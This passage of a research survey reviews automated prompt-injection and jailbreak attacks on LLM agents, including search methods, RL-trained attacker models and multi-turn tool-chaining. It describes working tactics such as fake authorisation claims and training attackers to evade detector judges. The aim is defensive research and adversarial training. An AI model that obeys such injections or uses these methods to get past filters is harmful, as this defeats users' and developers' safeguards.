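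Sequential search is also slower. The fiftieth query can't start until the forty-ninth has finished, whereas fifty independent attempts can all run at once.

### Reusing attacks on other tasks and models

If an attack found on one task also works on others, the developer can reuse it and run fewer searches. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tests whether attacks transfer in this way, using TAP and GCG on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. GCG places 15 optimised tokens, which usually look like gibberish, on each side of the attacker's instruction. TAP uses GPT-5 as the attacker model and produces readable text. The paper runs each search four times with different random seeds, then tests each resulting injection on the agent six times.

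Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP's injections succeeded in about 45 per cent of runs and GCG's in about 24 per cent. On two of the four task suites, a version of GCG that ignored the gradients and proposed tokens at random did about as well as the original, which suggests that access to the weights gave the attacker little advantage. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in under 5 per cent of runs.

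Some of these searches were for universal attacks, wrappers that an attacker can put around any goal. The search optimised each wrapper on 18 task pairs from three of AgentDojo's four suites. On Qwen3-4B, the universal TAP attacks did as well as those tailored to a single pair, and they were almost as effective on the travel suite, which the search had left out. On GPT-5, they worked on new tasks within the three suites used in the search but never in the travel suite. They still succeeded on 30 per cent of GPT-5's task pairs within four attempts, compared with about 14 per cent for tailored attacks.

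Universal attacks depend heavily on a strong attacker model. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6 to 36.6 per cent for tailored attacks and from 45.2 to 10.7 per cent for universal attacks.

Attacks worked much less well when moved to other models. The researchers took GCG strings that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models. The strings still succeeded in 22 to 36 per cent of runs on larger Qwen models, but in under 2 per cent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

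This transfer test covered only GCG strings, so it is weak evidence about readable attacks. In 2023, Chao and colleagues tried prompts that had broken Vicuna, a small open model, on GPT-4. PAIR's readable prompts worked 27 per cent of the time and GCG's strings 4 per cent, although GCG's did slightly better than PAIR's on GPT-3.5.

Readable attacks still may not carry over to GPT-5. The TAP attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B often imitated a system notice or some other authority, and GPT-5 tended to ignore these. Those that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal content for the task, or presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take before finishing the user's task. A developer who searches against a small model to save money may therefore collect kinds of attack that a stronger defender already resists.

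### The cost of each example

An attempt can mean anything from one short reply to a complete agent run.

| Search | Configuration | Most attempts per task | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Chao and colleagues | 30 conversations of 3 rounds | 90 | One chatbot reply |
| PAIR during training, Chen and colleagues | 30 rounds of 8 candidates | 240 | One reply to a short instruction |
| Genetic search, He and colleagues | 31 generations of 8 candidates | 248 | One agent run |
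| Agent swarm, Kurakin and colleagues | 16 agents with 20 tests each | 320 | One model turn after the injection |

Budgets of this size suit testing, because testers can use a small sample and want to know how one particular agent holds up against a persistent attacker. Chen and colleagues' test allows up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases, or at most 64,000 agent runs. The same search on all 19,157 of their training examples would take up to about 15 million runs.

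Failed searches add to the cost. If a search succeeds on a fraction $q$ of tasks, uses $m$ attempts on average when it succeeds and $B$ when it fails, the cost of each collected attack is

$$m + B\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

attempts. PAIR broke Vicuna for 88 per cent of goals, with 10 queries per success, which works out at about 22 queries for each attack collected. It broke Llama-2 for only 4 per cent of goals, with 56 queries per success, which works out at about 2,200. As the defender becomes more robust, each new training example costs far more to find.

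A judge that is too lenient also wastes searches, because a search that stops on a false success yields no usable attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that, of the attacks TAP's judge rated as successes, only 52 per cent worked on Qwen3-4B and 29 per cent on GPT-5. The attacker model may also refuse to write attacks. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47 per cent of search outcomes were empty or refused attacks, and changing its instructions and the scoring reduced this to about 23 per cent. The attacker model sometimes wrote injections that warned the defender not to trust them.

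In that study, a TAP search on one task pair took 0.6 hours on average, and a GCG search took 1.5 hours. At TAP's average, 19,157 searches run one after another would take about 16 months. He and colleagues conclude that TAP and genetic search are strong tests but impractical for generating thousands of injections, and they train an attacker model instead.

Chen and colleagues made search practical during training by batching the queries. In each round, the attacker model proposes injections, the defender replies to them, and the judge scores the replies. These three stages run in order, but each stage sends the requests for every example in the batch together. A 30-round search therefore takes 90 sequential stages regardless of batch size, as long as the hardware and the model providers can handle the load. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or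 about 54 seconds of GPU time per example, including the training itself.

Batching shortens the wait without reducing the number of queries. The GPU time also excludes the attacker and judge, which were Gemini models accessed over the internet. Chen and colleagues rejected gradient-based search as needing too much compute, at about one GPU-minute per example for the fastest methods. Their own method saves little GPU time by comparison, since it takes close to that long at 54 seconds.

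The examples were also short, and the defender used no tools. In an agent environment, each attempt takes several model calls in sequence, and a batch has to wait for its slowest run. Kurakin and colleagues avoid most of this delay by recording the agent's run up to the injection and testing only the next model turn, but this misses any attack that takes effect later in the task.

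## Training an attacker model with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the developer updates the attacker model's weights using the results of its attempts, so a success on one task makes success on the next more likely. After training, the model can write an injection string for a new task in a single pass. A search, by contrast, can use hundreds of attempts on one task without changing the attacker model.

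### Attack writing as a learning problem

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, treat the writing of an attack as a sequence of decisions. In slightly changed notation, the state before the attacker model writes its $t$-th token is

$$s_t = (g,\; c,\; w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $g$ is the attacker's goal, $c$ the user's task and its context, and $w_1$ to $w_{t-1}$ the tokens written so far. The action is the choice of the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. When the model stops writing, the tokens form the injection string.

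The environment then runs the defender with the string in place, and a grader checks the run. In the email example, the attacker model receives a reward of 1 if the assistant forwarded the bank statement and 0 if it did not. The same reward applies to every token in the string, so it doesn't show which words affected the result.

Training aims to maximise the average reward, which is the attack success rate (ASR) with one attempt per training case. The developer does not need the defender's weights, only the ability to run the defender and see whether each attack worked.

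### Learning from a group of attempts

The attackers described here all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each training case, the attacker model writes a group of $K$ candidate injection strings, and the system tests each one on the defender. Candidate $i$ then gets an advantage,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

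Suppose 2 of 8 candidates succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes the text of the two successes more likely and that of the six failures less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and the standard version also has a penalty that grows as the attacker model moves away from its starting model.

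If all eight candidates fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. When each candidate succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance of an informative group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With groups of eight, about 90 per cent of groups are informative when the attacker's success rate is 25 per cent. At a success rate of 1 per cent, about 8 per cent of groups are informative, and at 0.1 per cent only 0.8 per cent are, so the developer has to run the defender about a thousand times to get one informative group. This sparse reward is the main obstacle to training an attacker against a robust defender.

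### RL-Hammer and the easier target

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that plain GRPO reached an attack success rate of about 60 per cent against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with no special defence. The success rate stayed near zero against commercial models and models trained to resist injection. Training the attacker on the easy model before switching to a robust one did not help, because the attacker overfitted to the easy model and its rewards remained close to zero after the switch.

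However, partway through training on the easy model, the attacker occasionally wrote injections that also worked on the robust one. Wen and colleagues' method, RL-Hammer, therefore trains against both models at once. An injection earns a reward of 1 if it works on both models, $\alpha$ if it works only on the robust one, $1-\alpha$ if only on the easy one, and 0 if on neither.

If two of eight candidates break only the easy model and the rest fail, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The attacker therefore gets a full-strength update from a group that would have produced no update with the robust model alone. The drawback is that, early on, the attacker learns only what works on the easy model, and $\alpha$ has no effect until some candidates break the robust one.

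RL-Hammer also removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, since the attacker does not need to keep its general abilities. Even a small penalty led to clearly worse attacks. An injection earns a reward only if the attacker encloses it in special markers. Without this rule, the attacker wrote very long, repetitive text. A separate reward for the format alone also failed, because the attacker learned the format and neglected the attack.

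The attacker is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained mainly on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only the tool the user needs and the tool the attacker wants it to call. On 100 held-out cases, apparently with one attempt each, its attack success rate was 98 per cent against GPT-4o and 92 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wen and colleagues claim at least 80 per cent on every target, but their table lists 77 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet and 72 per cent for GPT-5.

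In one InjecAgent case, the user wants to open a recipe page that contains a request to transfer $500. Wang and colleagues report that an undefended Llama model ignored the request in the benchmark's original wording. After 20 passes through the training data, the attacker kept the request but added claims that all authorisation was complete and that no explanation was needed, and the model made the transfer. RL-Hammer also trained an attack specifically against the model that Wang and colleagues had taught to resist injections, but that attack failed.

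AgentDojo is harder, because the agent has all the environment's tools and has to fill in the right arguments. The ASR there was 51 per cent on GPT-4o and 26 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wen and colleagues presented the attacker's request as if it came from the user, the agents completed it only 63 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively. The agents' limited ability therefore explains much of the drop from InjecAgent.

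Transfer to other models was uneven. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded on 56 per cent of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 1 per cent against GPT-5. The attacker trained against GPT-5 succeeded on 63 per cent against GPT-4o. Attackers also adapt their style to the target. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a defence that adds learned gates to a model's attention, describes the RL-Hammer injections optimised against SecAlign as long and repetitive. It describes those optimised against its own defence as short claims that the agent already has the necessary permissions.

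A developer can add further terms to the reward. A judge model used as a detector flagged 85 per cent of RL-Hammer's injections. After Wen and colleagues added a reward for avoiding that judge, the judge flagged none, and the attack success rate was still 97 per cent. An attacker can therefore learn to get past both a filter and the agent behind it.

### Exploration and rare successes in PISmith

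*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's failure against robust models to two effects. When only a few candidates succeed, the attacker copies their wording and stops trying other approaches. The many failures in each batch also dilute the training signal from the few successes.

The penalty in standard GRPO has two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

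Here $\pi$ is the attacker model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the attacker's token choices are, and the second term grows as its text becomes less likely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Reducing the penalty therefore encourages variety but also keeps the attacker close to a model with little knowledge of attacks. RL-Hammer drops both terms, while PISmith keeps only the entropy.

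PISmith adjusts the strength of both its remedies to the average reward, using

$$u = \max\left(0,\; \frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}\right).$$

The entropy bonus has weight $0.001 + 0.009u$, and the advantage of each success is multiplied by $1+4u$. In the example with 2 successes in 8, $u$ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 3, so the advantage of a success rises from 1.73 to about 5.2, while the advantage of a failure stays at −0.58. The entropy bonus switches off once the text is varied enough, because raising entropy further produces incoherent strings.

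Yin, Geng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker model on 100 question-answering cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B, then tested it on 13 benchmarks of questions and documents, without tools. On average, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time with one attempt, compared with 5 per cent for plain GRPO and 48 per cent for RL-Hammer, which they retrained with the same 4-billion-parameter model. PISmith's success rate fell to 9 per cent without the entropy bonus and to 57 per cent without the extra weight on successes.

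The attacker's prompt in these tests already supplied part of the strategy, which was to claim that the relevant facts had changed and that the attacker's request was now a required step. The other reinforcement learning methods used the same prompt, so the comparison between them is fair, but the results are weaker evidence of how well any of them would find a new strategy.

Yin, Geng and colleagues trained the attacker on half of the attacker goals in AgentDojo's workspace suite and tested it on the full benchmark. It succeeded in 62 per cent of cases against GPT-4o-mini with one attempt and 78 per cent with ten. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 24 and 38 per cent. Adding the GitHub tasks from AgentDyn to the training data raised the GPT-5-nano rates to 52 and 75 per cent, so the narrow training data partly explained the earlier low rates.

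PISmith's remedies still require at least one successful attack. If every candidate fails, the multiplier reaches 5, but the advantages it multiplies are zero. The entropy bonus can still change the attacker's writing, but not in any particular direction.

### Ranking failures in AutoInject

AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject*, gets a signal from failed attempts. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a feedback model, compares each candidate with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. This estimate is usually different for each candidate, so the rewards within a group differ even when every attack fails. The full reward is

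$$R = 0.7\,r_{\mathrm{sec}} + 0.3\,r_{\mathrm{util}} + \gamma\, r_{\mathrm{pref}},$$

where $r_{\mathrm{sec}}$ is the success of the attack, $r_{\mathrm{util}}$ the completion of the user's task, and $r_{\mathrm{pref}}$ the comparison score. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 once the attacker has used half its query budget, so real successes matter more later on.

When every attack fails and the user's task has the same outcome each time, the update depends entirely on the feedback model's scores. GRPO rescales the rewards, so even tiny differences in those scores produce advantages of normal size. If the feedback model is wrong about what would fool the defender, the attacker learns the wrong strategy until a real success corrects it.

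On AgentDojo's banking suite, the attack success rate against GPT-5-nano was 37 per cent with the comparison score and 25 per cent without it. The score made less difference against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, where the rate was 98 per cent with it and 95 per cent without, because attacks succeeded often enough for the attacker to learn from those successes directly.

The optional user-task term favours attacks in which the agent still completes the user's request, which a user is less likely to notice. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr report a utility under attack of 90 per cent for GPT-5-nano, higher than its benign utility of 80 per cent. But they count a case as completed if any successful attack found for it left the user's task intact. Choosing from many runs may explain some of the increase.

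AutoInject's attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes at most 30 tokens, which follow a fixed, hand-written injection. AutoInject trains the attacker from scratch on each pair of user task and attacker goal, with up to 260 queries, so it is closer to a search than to a reusable attacker. Within that query budget, its attack success rate on the full AgentDojo benchmark was 58 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11 per cent against GPT-5-nano.

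Some of the strings AutoInject finds are reusable, however. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr took strings that had worked on GPT-5-nano in the banking suite and tried them on eight task pairs from all four suites. Against GPT-4o-mini, the strings succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an RL-Hammer attacker trained on 114 banking tasks. Against GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer did better, succeeding 25 per cent of the time compared with 10 per cent for the AutoInject strings. Eight pairs are too few to rank the methods, and the AutoInject strings came from five source pairs chosen for their high success rates.

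### A curriculum of stronger targets

Against the newest models, the attacker may have no successes to reinforce. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained PISmith and RL-Hammer attackers directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Both methods had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDyn, even with ten attempts per case.

Their solution is a curriculum that trains one 4-billion-parameter attacker with PISmith's algorithm against a series of increasingly robust models. Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and test it against the next target on the training cases. If it succeeds at least once, they start training; otherwise, they choose an easier target.

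The successful training sequence pitted the attacker against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. After the GPT-5-nano stage, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After the Luna stage, it succeeded in 1.9 per cent of attempts, across about 11 of the 180 training tasks. This was enough for training against Terra to raise the ASR on the full benchmark to 18 per cent with one attempt and 45 per cent with ten. Skipping the Luna stage left the ten-attempt rate at 1.6 per cent.

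The full benchmark includes the 180 GitHub cases used in training, which raises the overall success rate. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded on 58 per cent of the GitHub cases, 45 per cent of the daily-life cases and 32 per cent of the shopping cases. On AgentDojo, which was not used in training, it succeeded on 30 per cent.

Training first against an easy target can weaken the final attacker. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the final ten-attempt ASR against Luna from 87.5 to 1.4 per cent. In one published example, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini told the agent in capital letters to cancel the user's task. This worked on that model, but stronger models learn to reject such commands, which may explain the drop. From the GPT-5-nano stage onwards, the attacker left the user's task in place and presented its own goal as a step that had to come first, even though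 its prompt asked for urgent-sounding text that overrode the task.

The trained attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. With ten attempts per case, its attack success rate (ASR) was 22 per cent on Gemini-3.6-flash, 47 per cent on GPT-6-Luna and 95 per cent on DeepSeek-v4-flash. It reached 87 per cent on a Qwen model fine-tuned to resist adaptive injections. Before training, the same 4-billion-parameter model had failed completely on five of the six new targets. The trained attacker's ASR was only 7 per cent on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models.

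A developer can also reuse an attacker from one model release on the next. Further training the attacker against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its ten-attempt ASR on that model from 36 to 82 per cent. Without more training, the updated attacker succeeded on 74 per cent of cases against Muse-Spark-1.3, a newer version that Meta reports is more resistant to injection.

### What training the attacker costs

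A developer who wants training data needs attacks on thousands of tasks, and a trained attacker can supply them with little extra effort. In the tests on Meta-SecAlign-8B, one PISmith attacker trained on 100 cases wrote ten injections for each of 1,700 cases. At a success rate of 87 per cent, that is nearly 15,000 working injections, although many may use the same strategy.

Yin, Geng and colleagues count 15,000 queries for training the attacker and ten more for each test case. TAP needed no training but used about 48 queries per case. On these figures, the trained attacker needs fewer queries in total after about 390 cases. For 10,000 cases, it would take 115,000 queries and TAP about 483,000. TAP's average success rate was also much lower, at 11 per cent, but it wrote its attacks with the same 4-billion-parameter model without the training. A search with a stronger attacker model would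 probably have done better.

The amount of initial training required varies widely. The figures below for RL-Hammer and the curriculum are calculated from the published settings, and the curriculum figure assumes PISmith's defaults.

| Method | Attacker size | Training | Injections tried in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 8 billion | 40 passes over 310 goals, about 1,550 updates | About 99,000, each on two targets |
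| PISmith | 4 billion | 10 passes over 100 cases | 15,000 |
| AutoInject | 1.5 billion | 5 to 32 iterations per task pair | Up to 260 per pair |
| Curriculum | 4 billion | Three stages over 180 cases | About 27,000 per stage |

Each query to the target is a single decision in InjecAgent but a whole agent run in AgentDyn. AgentDyn tasks average 7.1 steps, so the 27,000 runs in each stage of the curriculum take about 190,000 agent steps. Yin, Jin and colleagues could not afford a stage against GPT-5.6-Sol. Wen and colleagues add that a model provider may notice so many hostile queries and ban the account, though a developer attacking its own model does not face this risk.

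Search can still outperform reinforcement learning when attackers are limited to a small number of runs. Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo and four earlier attacks, including RL-Hammer and PISmith, the same number of runs, equal to six rounds of AutoDojo's search. With no defence in place, AutoDojo had a success rate of 52 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier attack. Its lead was smaller against stronger defences such as the filter PIGuard. However, Ma and colleagues were testing their own method, and its search began from a set of attacks that included some by RL-Hammer. Such a short test also gives a reinforcement learning attacker little chance to make up for the effort of training it.

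### Which attacks to keep

When an attacker is trained to evaluate a defender, the evaluator runs only the final attacker, on held-out tasks. Early training attempts come from a weaker attacker, so counting them would make the defender look safer than it is. Training also gives the attacker many tries at the same goal. RL-Hammer's settings, for example, allow 320 candidates per training goal, so a success among them is not comparable with a success on the first try at a new goal.

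The early successes are worth keeping for adversarial training because each is an input on which the defender failed. If 40 per cent of the candidates in a PISmith training run succeeded, the log would contain 6,000 usable attacks without any further queries. The log may also preserve strategies that the attacker later abandoned. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern, so the finished attacker might never produce the others.

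The developer should keep only the attacks that worked on the model being defended. In joint training, this means discarding injections that worked only on the easier target. In a curriculum, the attacks from earlier stages worked on other models, so the developer has to rerun them on the final one. Logged attacks also go out of date if the defender trains alongside the attacker, as in the self-play that Wallace and colleagues use for GPT-Red, because an attack that worked on an earlier version of the defender may fail on the current one.

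## Multi-turn manipulation and harmful requests from the user

A user who wants to misuse an agent can type the harmful request directly, rather than hiding instructions in an email. If the agent refuses, the user can reword the request or work towards it over several messages. To refuse, the agent has to recognise the harm, sometimes from a series of messages that each look innocent.

### Harm as completed action

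Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote the 110 harmful agent tasks in *AgentHarm* by hand because tasks generated by language models were unrealistic and of low quality. There are ten tasks for each of 11 kinds of harm, and each task needs between two and eight different tools, usually in a particular order. In one fraud task, the user wants a fake passport, so the agent has to search for a seller, open the seller's page and send an order by email. The tools are simple programs that return prepared results, so no real seller receives anything. Each task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about the first tool, which makes 440 in total.

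For the passport task, a program checks that the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email orders a passport with the given personal details. The agent gets partial credit for passing some of the checks, and the average over all tasks is its harm score. An agent that agrees to help but emails an invented address therefore scores lower than one that places the order.

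Grading actions in this way matters because jailbroken models often start to comply and then stop. A chatbot that stops partway may already have given away the dangerous information, but an agent that stops before sending the email has not ordered anything. A jailbreak could also impair a model so much that it cannot finish a long task. To test for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each task, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. With a jailbreak template adapted from one used on chatbots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82 per cent on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, the same as on the harmless ones. The template raised its overall harm score from 13.5 to 68.7 per cent, with one attempt per task.

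Agents also refused less often than chatbots. GPT-4o refused 50 per cent of the agent tasks but 73 per cent of similar requests that needed only a written answer. Under the template, the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 30 and 73 per cent. One model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused more as an agent under the template. All these models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but they are a reason not to assume that safety training on chat carries over to tool use.

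### Generating harmful tasks for a particular agent

AgentHarm's tasks depend on its own tools, so a developer whose agent has different tools needs new tasks. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates them from the agent's tool list. For each broad category of harm, GPT-5 names six specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, and then writes five tasks for each outcome. It is given the tasks it has already written, and each new task must have a different sequence of tool calls or a different source of the harm, which can be either the user or hostile content in the environment. Including the earlier tasks raised the number of distinct tool sequences per agent and category from 18.3 to 28.4.

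An attacker model then rewrites each task that the defender refused, up to three times, using a list of strategies such as false authority and urgency. Each rewrite starts a new conversation. The attacker's input also includes the log of the defender's last run. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and GPT-5-mini as the defender, 45.6 per cent of the refused tasks eventually succeeded, compared with 37.8 per cent when the attacker had only its own earlier drafts.

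Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller attacker, with 8 billion parameters, first on 1,950 of R1's successful attempts and then with GRPO. Its success rate on refused tasks rose from 25.9 to 49.7 per cent against GPT-5-mini, and from 25.5 to 54.3 per cent against GPT-5. Part of the reward is for preserving the harmful intent and the planned tool calls. Without that term, the attacker could earn reward by turning the request into a harmless one.

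These rates leave out tasks that worked without rewriting. With those included, the trained attacker succeeded on 74.7 per cent of tasks against GPT-5-mini, which implies that about half of the tasks worked as first written. The defenders ran at their lowest reasoning effort to save money, which may have made them easier to attack. Among refused tasks, the attacker succeeded more often when the harm came from the user (57.6 per cent) than when it came from the environment (48.9 per cent).

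### Steering a conversation over several turns

An attacker can start with a neutral topic and move towards a harmful request in small steps. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for chat models without tools.

1. A planner model writes several plans for a harmful goal. Each has a persona, a context, an approach and an outline of the turns.
2. An attacker model writes the next message from the plan and the conversation so far.
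3. The target replies, and a verifier model scores the reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance).
4. If the score has fallen since the last turn, an optimiser rewrites the message, up to four times. Otherwise the conversation moves on.
5. If the plan runs out before any reply scores 5, the planner extends it until the conversation reaches the turn limit.

The standard setting allows ten plans of seven turns each, or up to 70 turns per goal before any rewriting. Attacks succeeded on 94.3 per cent of goals against GPT-4o and 98.1 per cent against DeepSeek V3. They succeeded on 96.2 per cent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with a larger budget of 50 plans and ten turns.

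Much of this success comes from the extra turns. With ten plans and no rewriting, two-turn conversations succeeded on 19.5 per cent of goals against a small Llama model already trained to resist multi-turn attacks, and eight-turn conversations succeeded on 92.7 per cent. Ten-turn conversations succeeded slightly less often, at 87.8 per cent, perhaps because the models lost track of the long history.

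Rahman and colleagues turned these attacks into a training set, XGuard-Train, with 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful goals. Where an attack had worked, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 14,000 of the conversations, mixed with general instruction data. X-Teaming's success rate against the resulting model was 22.6 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent for a model trained on the general data alone.

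However, their results table gives 52.2 per cent for the same trained model, with a note that this figure comes from the larger attack budget. The rate for a model trained on SafeMTData, an older and smaller set, is 49.1 per cent in the text and 93.7 per cent in the table. If the budget explains these gaps, training made the model harder to break but left it vulnerable to a more persistent attacker. SafeMTData came from a different attack method, ActorAttack, and protected against it better than XGuard-Train did. ActorAttack's success rate was 8.9 per cent against the model trained on SafeMTData and 18.9 per cent against the one trained on XGuard-Train.

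XGuard-Train is evidence only about chatbots. None of the three agent studies in this section, *AgentHarm*, *SIRAJ* and *STAC*, trains a defender on the attacks it collects.

### Chains of harmless tool calls

Each step of a conversation with an agent can be a real action. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to destroy an important document. The user first asks the agent to compress the file to save space, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and finally to delete all compressed files. Each request is routine on its own, but together they destroy the document.

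STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) builds such chains automatically. A generator model plans two to six tool calls, only the last of which may be harmful. A verifier model runs each call in the environment and repairs those that fail. Without this step, a chain of six calls that each work 90 per cent of the time would work only about half the time. Another model then writes an innocent-looking user message for every call except the last. These messages, together with those calls and their results, form a ready-made conversation history. A planner model continues the conversation and has up to three messages to get the defender to make the final call.

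Li, He and colleagues built 483 cases and tested eight models. The average attack success rate was 80.0 per cent after the first message and 91.2 per cent after the third. A judge model rated fewer than 2 per cent of the attackers' messages as harmful. GPT-4.1 served as generator, verifier, planner and judge, and neither people nor another judge model independently checked the success rates.

On 390 of the cases, the planner succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time with one message and no history, compared with 95.1 per cent for the full method. The chain therefore raises the success rate considerably, but most of the final requests look acceptable on their own. X-Teaming, adapted to agents, succeeded 61.5 per cent of the time under its own judge. MT-AgentRisk, a 2026 method that splits an openly harmful task into steps, reached 53.2 per cent on a smaller set of attacks, and the judge rated 27.4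 per cent of its messages as harmful.

In the main tests, the attacker has full knowledge of the environment's tools and data, which an outsider usually would not have. On 32 tasks with real file and browser tools, where the attacker saw only the tool descriptions, the success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5 per cent. It fell to 12.5 per cent when the planner had to improvise instead of following a prepared chain.

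All the defences Li, He and colleagues tried add text to the system prompt. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on GPT-4.1 after one message and after three.

| Addition to the system prompt | After one message | After three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Markers that separate user text from system text | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A list of ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
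| Summarise the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms against benefits before each tool call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield: guidelines drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits helped most at first, but the attacker soon found ways around it. ToolShield held up better. It is also the closest of these defenses to adversarial training because it learns from attack runs. However, it stores the lessons as text without changing the model's weights. Its guidelines came from attacks in the test environments, so the result does not show how well they would work elsewhere.

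### GPT-Red's refusal environments

Wallace and colleagues include harmful user requests in GPT-Red's training. In this part of the training, the attacker model tries to steer a conversation towards help that the defender's policy forbids, in one turn or over several. For example, a conversation about fixing a software bug might turn into a request for help with malware.

A rubric for each type of violation measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker's reward rises with this score, and the defender tries to keep it low. The defender can refuse or use safe completion, in which it helps as far as it safely can and leaves out the harmful part. Because the score is graded, the attacker can learn even when no attack fully succeeds.

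Two filters block easy ways of scoring well. The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to transform it, for instance by translating it, because the answer would score as harmful without telling the user anything new. The second rejects attacks that do not look like plausible user conversations.

Rubrics can also cover harms that have no ready-made classifier. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out that content-safety datasets contain few if any examples of harms such as data theft and malware generation. They had a large language model write a rubric for each harmful goal from a plain description. A judge model then used these rubrics to reward an 8-billion-parameter attacker. The trained attacker also did better than the original model on goals left out of training,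 as measured by separate detectors. Its targets were chat models without tools.

According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red's refusal environments also score the defender's answer in a conversation, not a series of completed actions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has been trained less on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks of content policy than on its other tasks. Their main robustness results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection, so these results are not evidence that the model resists a user who works towards a harmful request over many turns.

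Safe completion is also harder to define for actions. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o write a post discouraging self-harm when the task asked for one encouraging it. That avoided the harm, but the agent still published something the user had not asked for.

### Deciding which turn was wrong

An attack on one message gives a clear training example, because the defender should have answered that message differently. In a chain, the harm may appear only at the end. If a developer trains the defender with one reward for the whole run, the update has the form

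$$A\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid H_t),$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the run, $a_t$ the defender's action at step $t$, $H_t$ its input at that step and $L$ the number of steps. In the document example, $A$ is negative, and the update makes all three actions less likely by the same rule. The defender learns to avoid compressing files as well as destroying them. Ordinary tasks in the training mix can offset this by rewarding file compression, but only if they include the same kinds of steps.

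STAC's ready-made histories suggest a way around the problem. The defender did not choose the earlier actions in the history, so a developer can leave them out of the update and train only on what the defender does next. This assumes that the last step is the right place to stop. A defender that could recognize the plan earlier might do better to keep the original file or ask the user before deleting anything.

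A conversation that escalates gradually may have no single turn where the model went wrong. Suppose X-Teaming's verifier scores four successive replies 1, 2, 4 and 5. Replacing the fourth reply with a refusal leaves the third, which is already largely harmful, as an example of acceptable behaviour. Replacing the second reply with a refusal could teach the model to refuse people who have an innocent interest in the subject.

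A late refusal can also hide harm the agent has already done. In one AgentHarm task, the user asks for threatening messages on several platforms, and an agent that refuses after the first email has still sent a threat. AgentHarm therefore scores harm separately from the refusal rate and gives partial credit for completed steps.

### The cost of long runs

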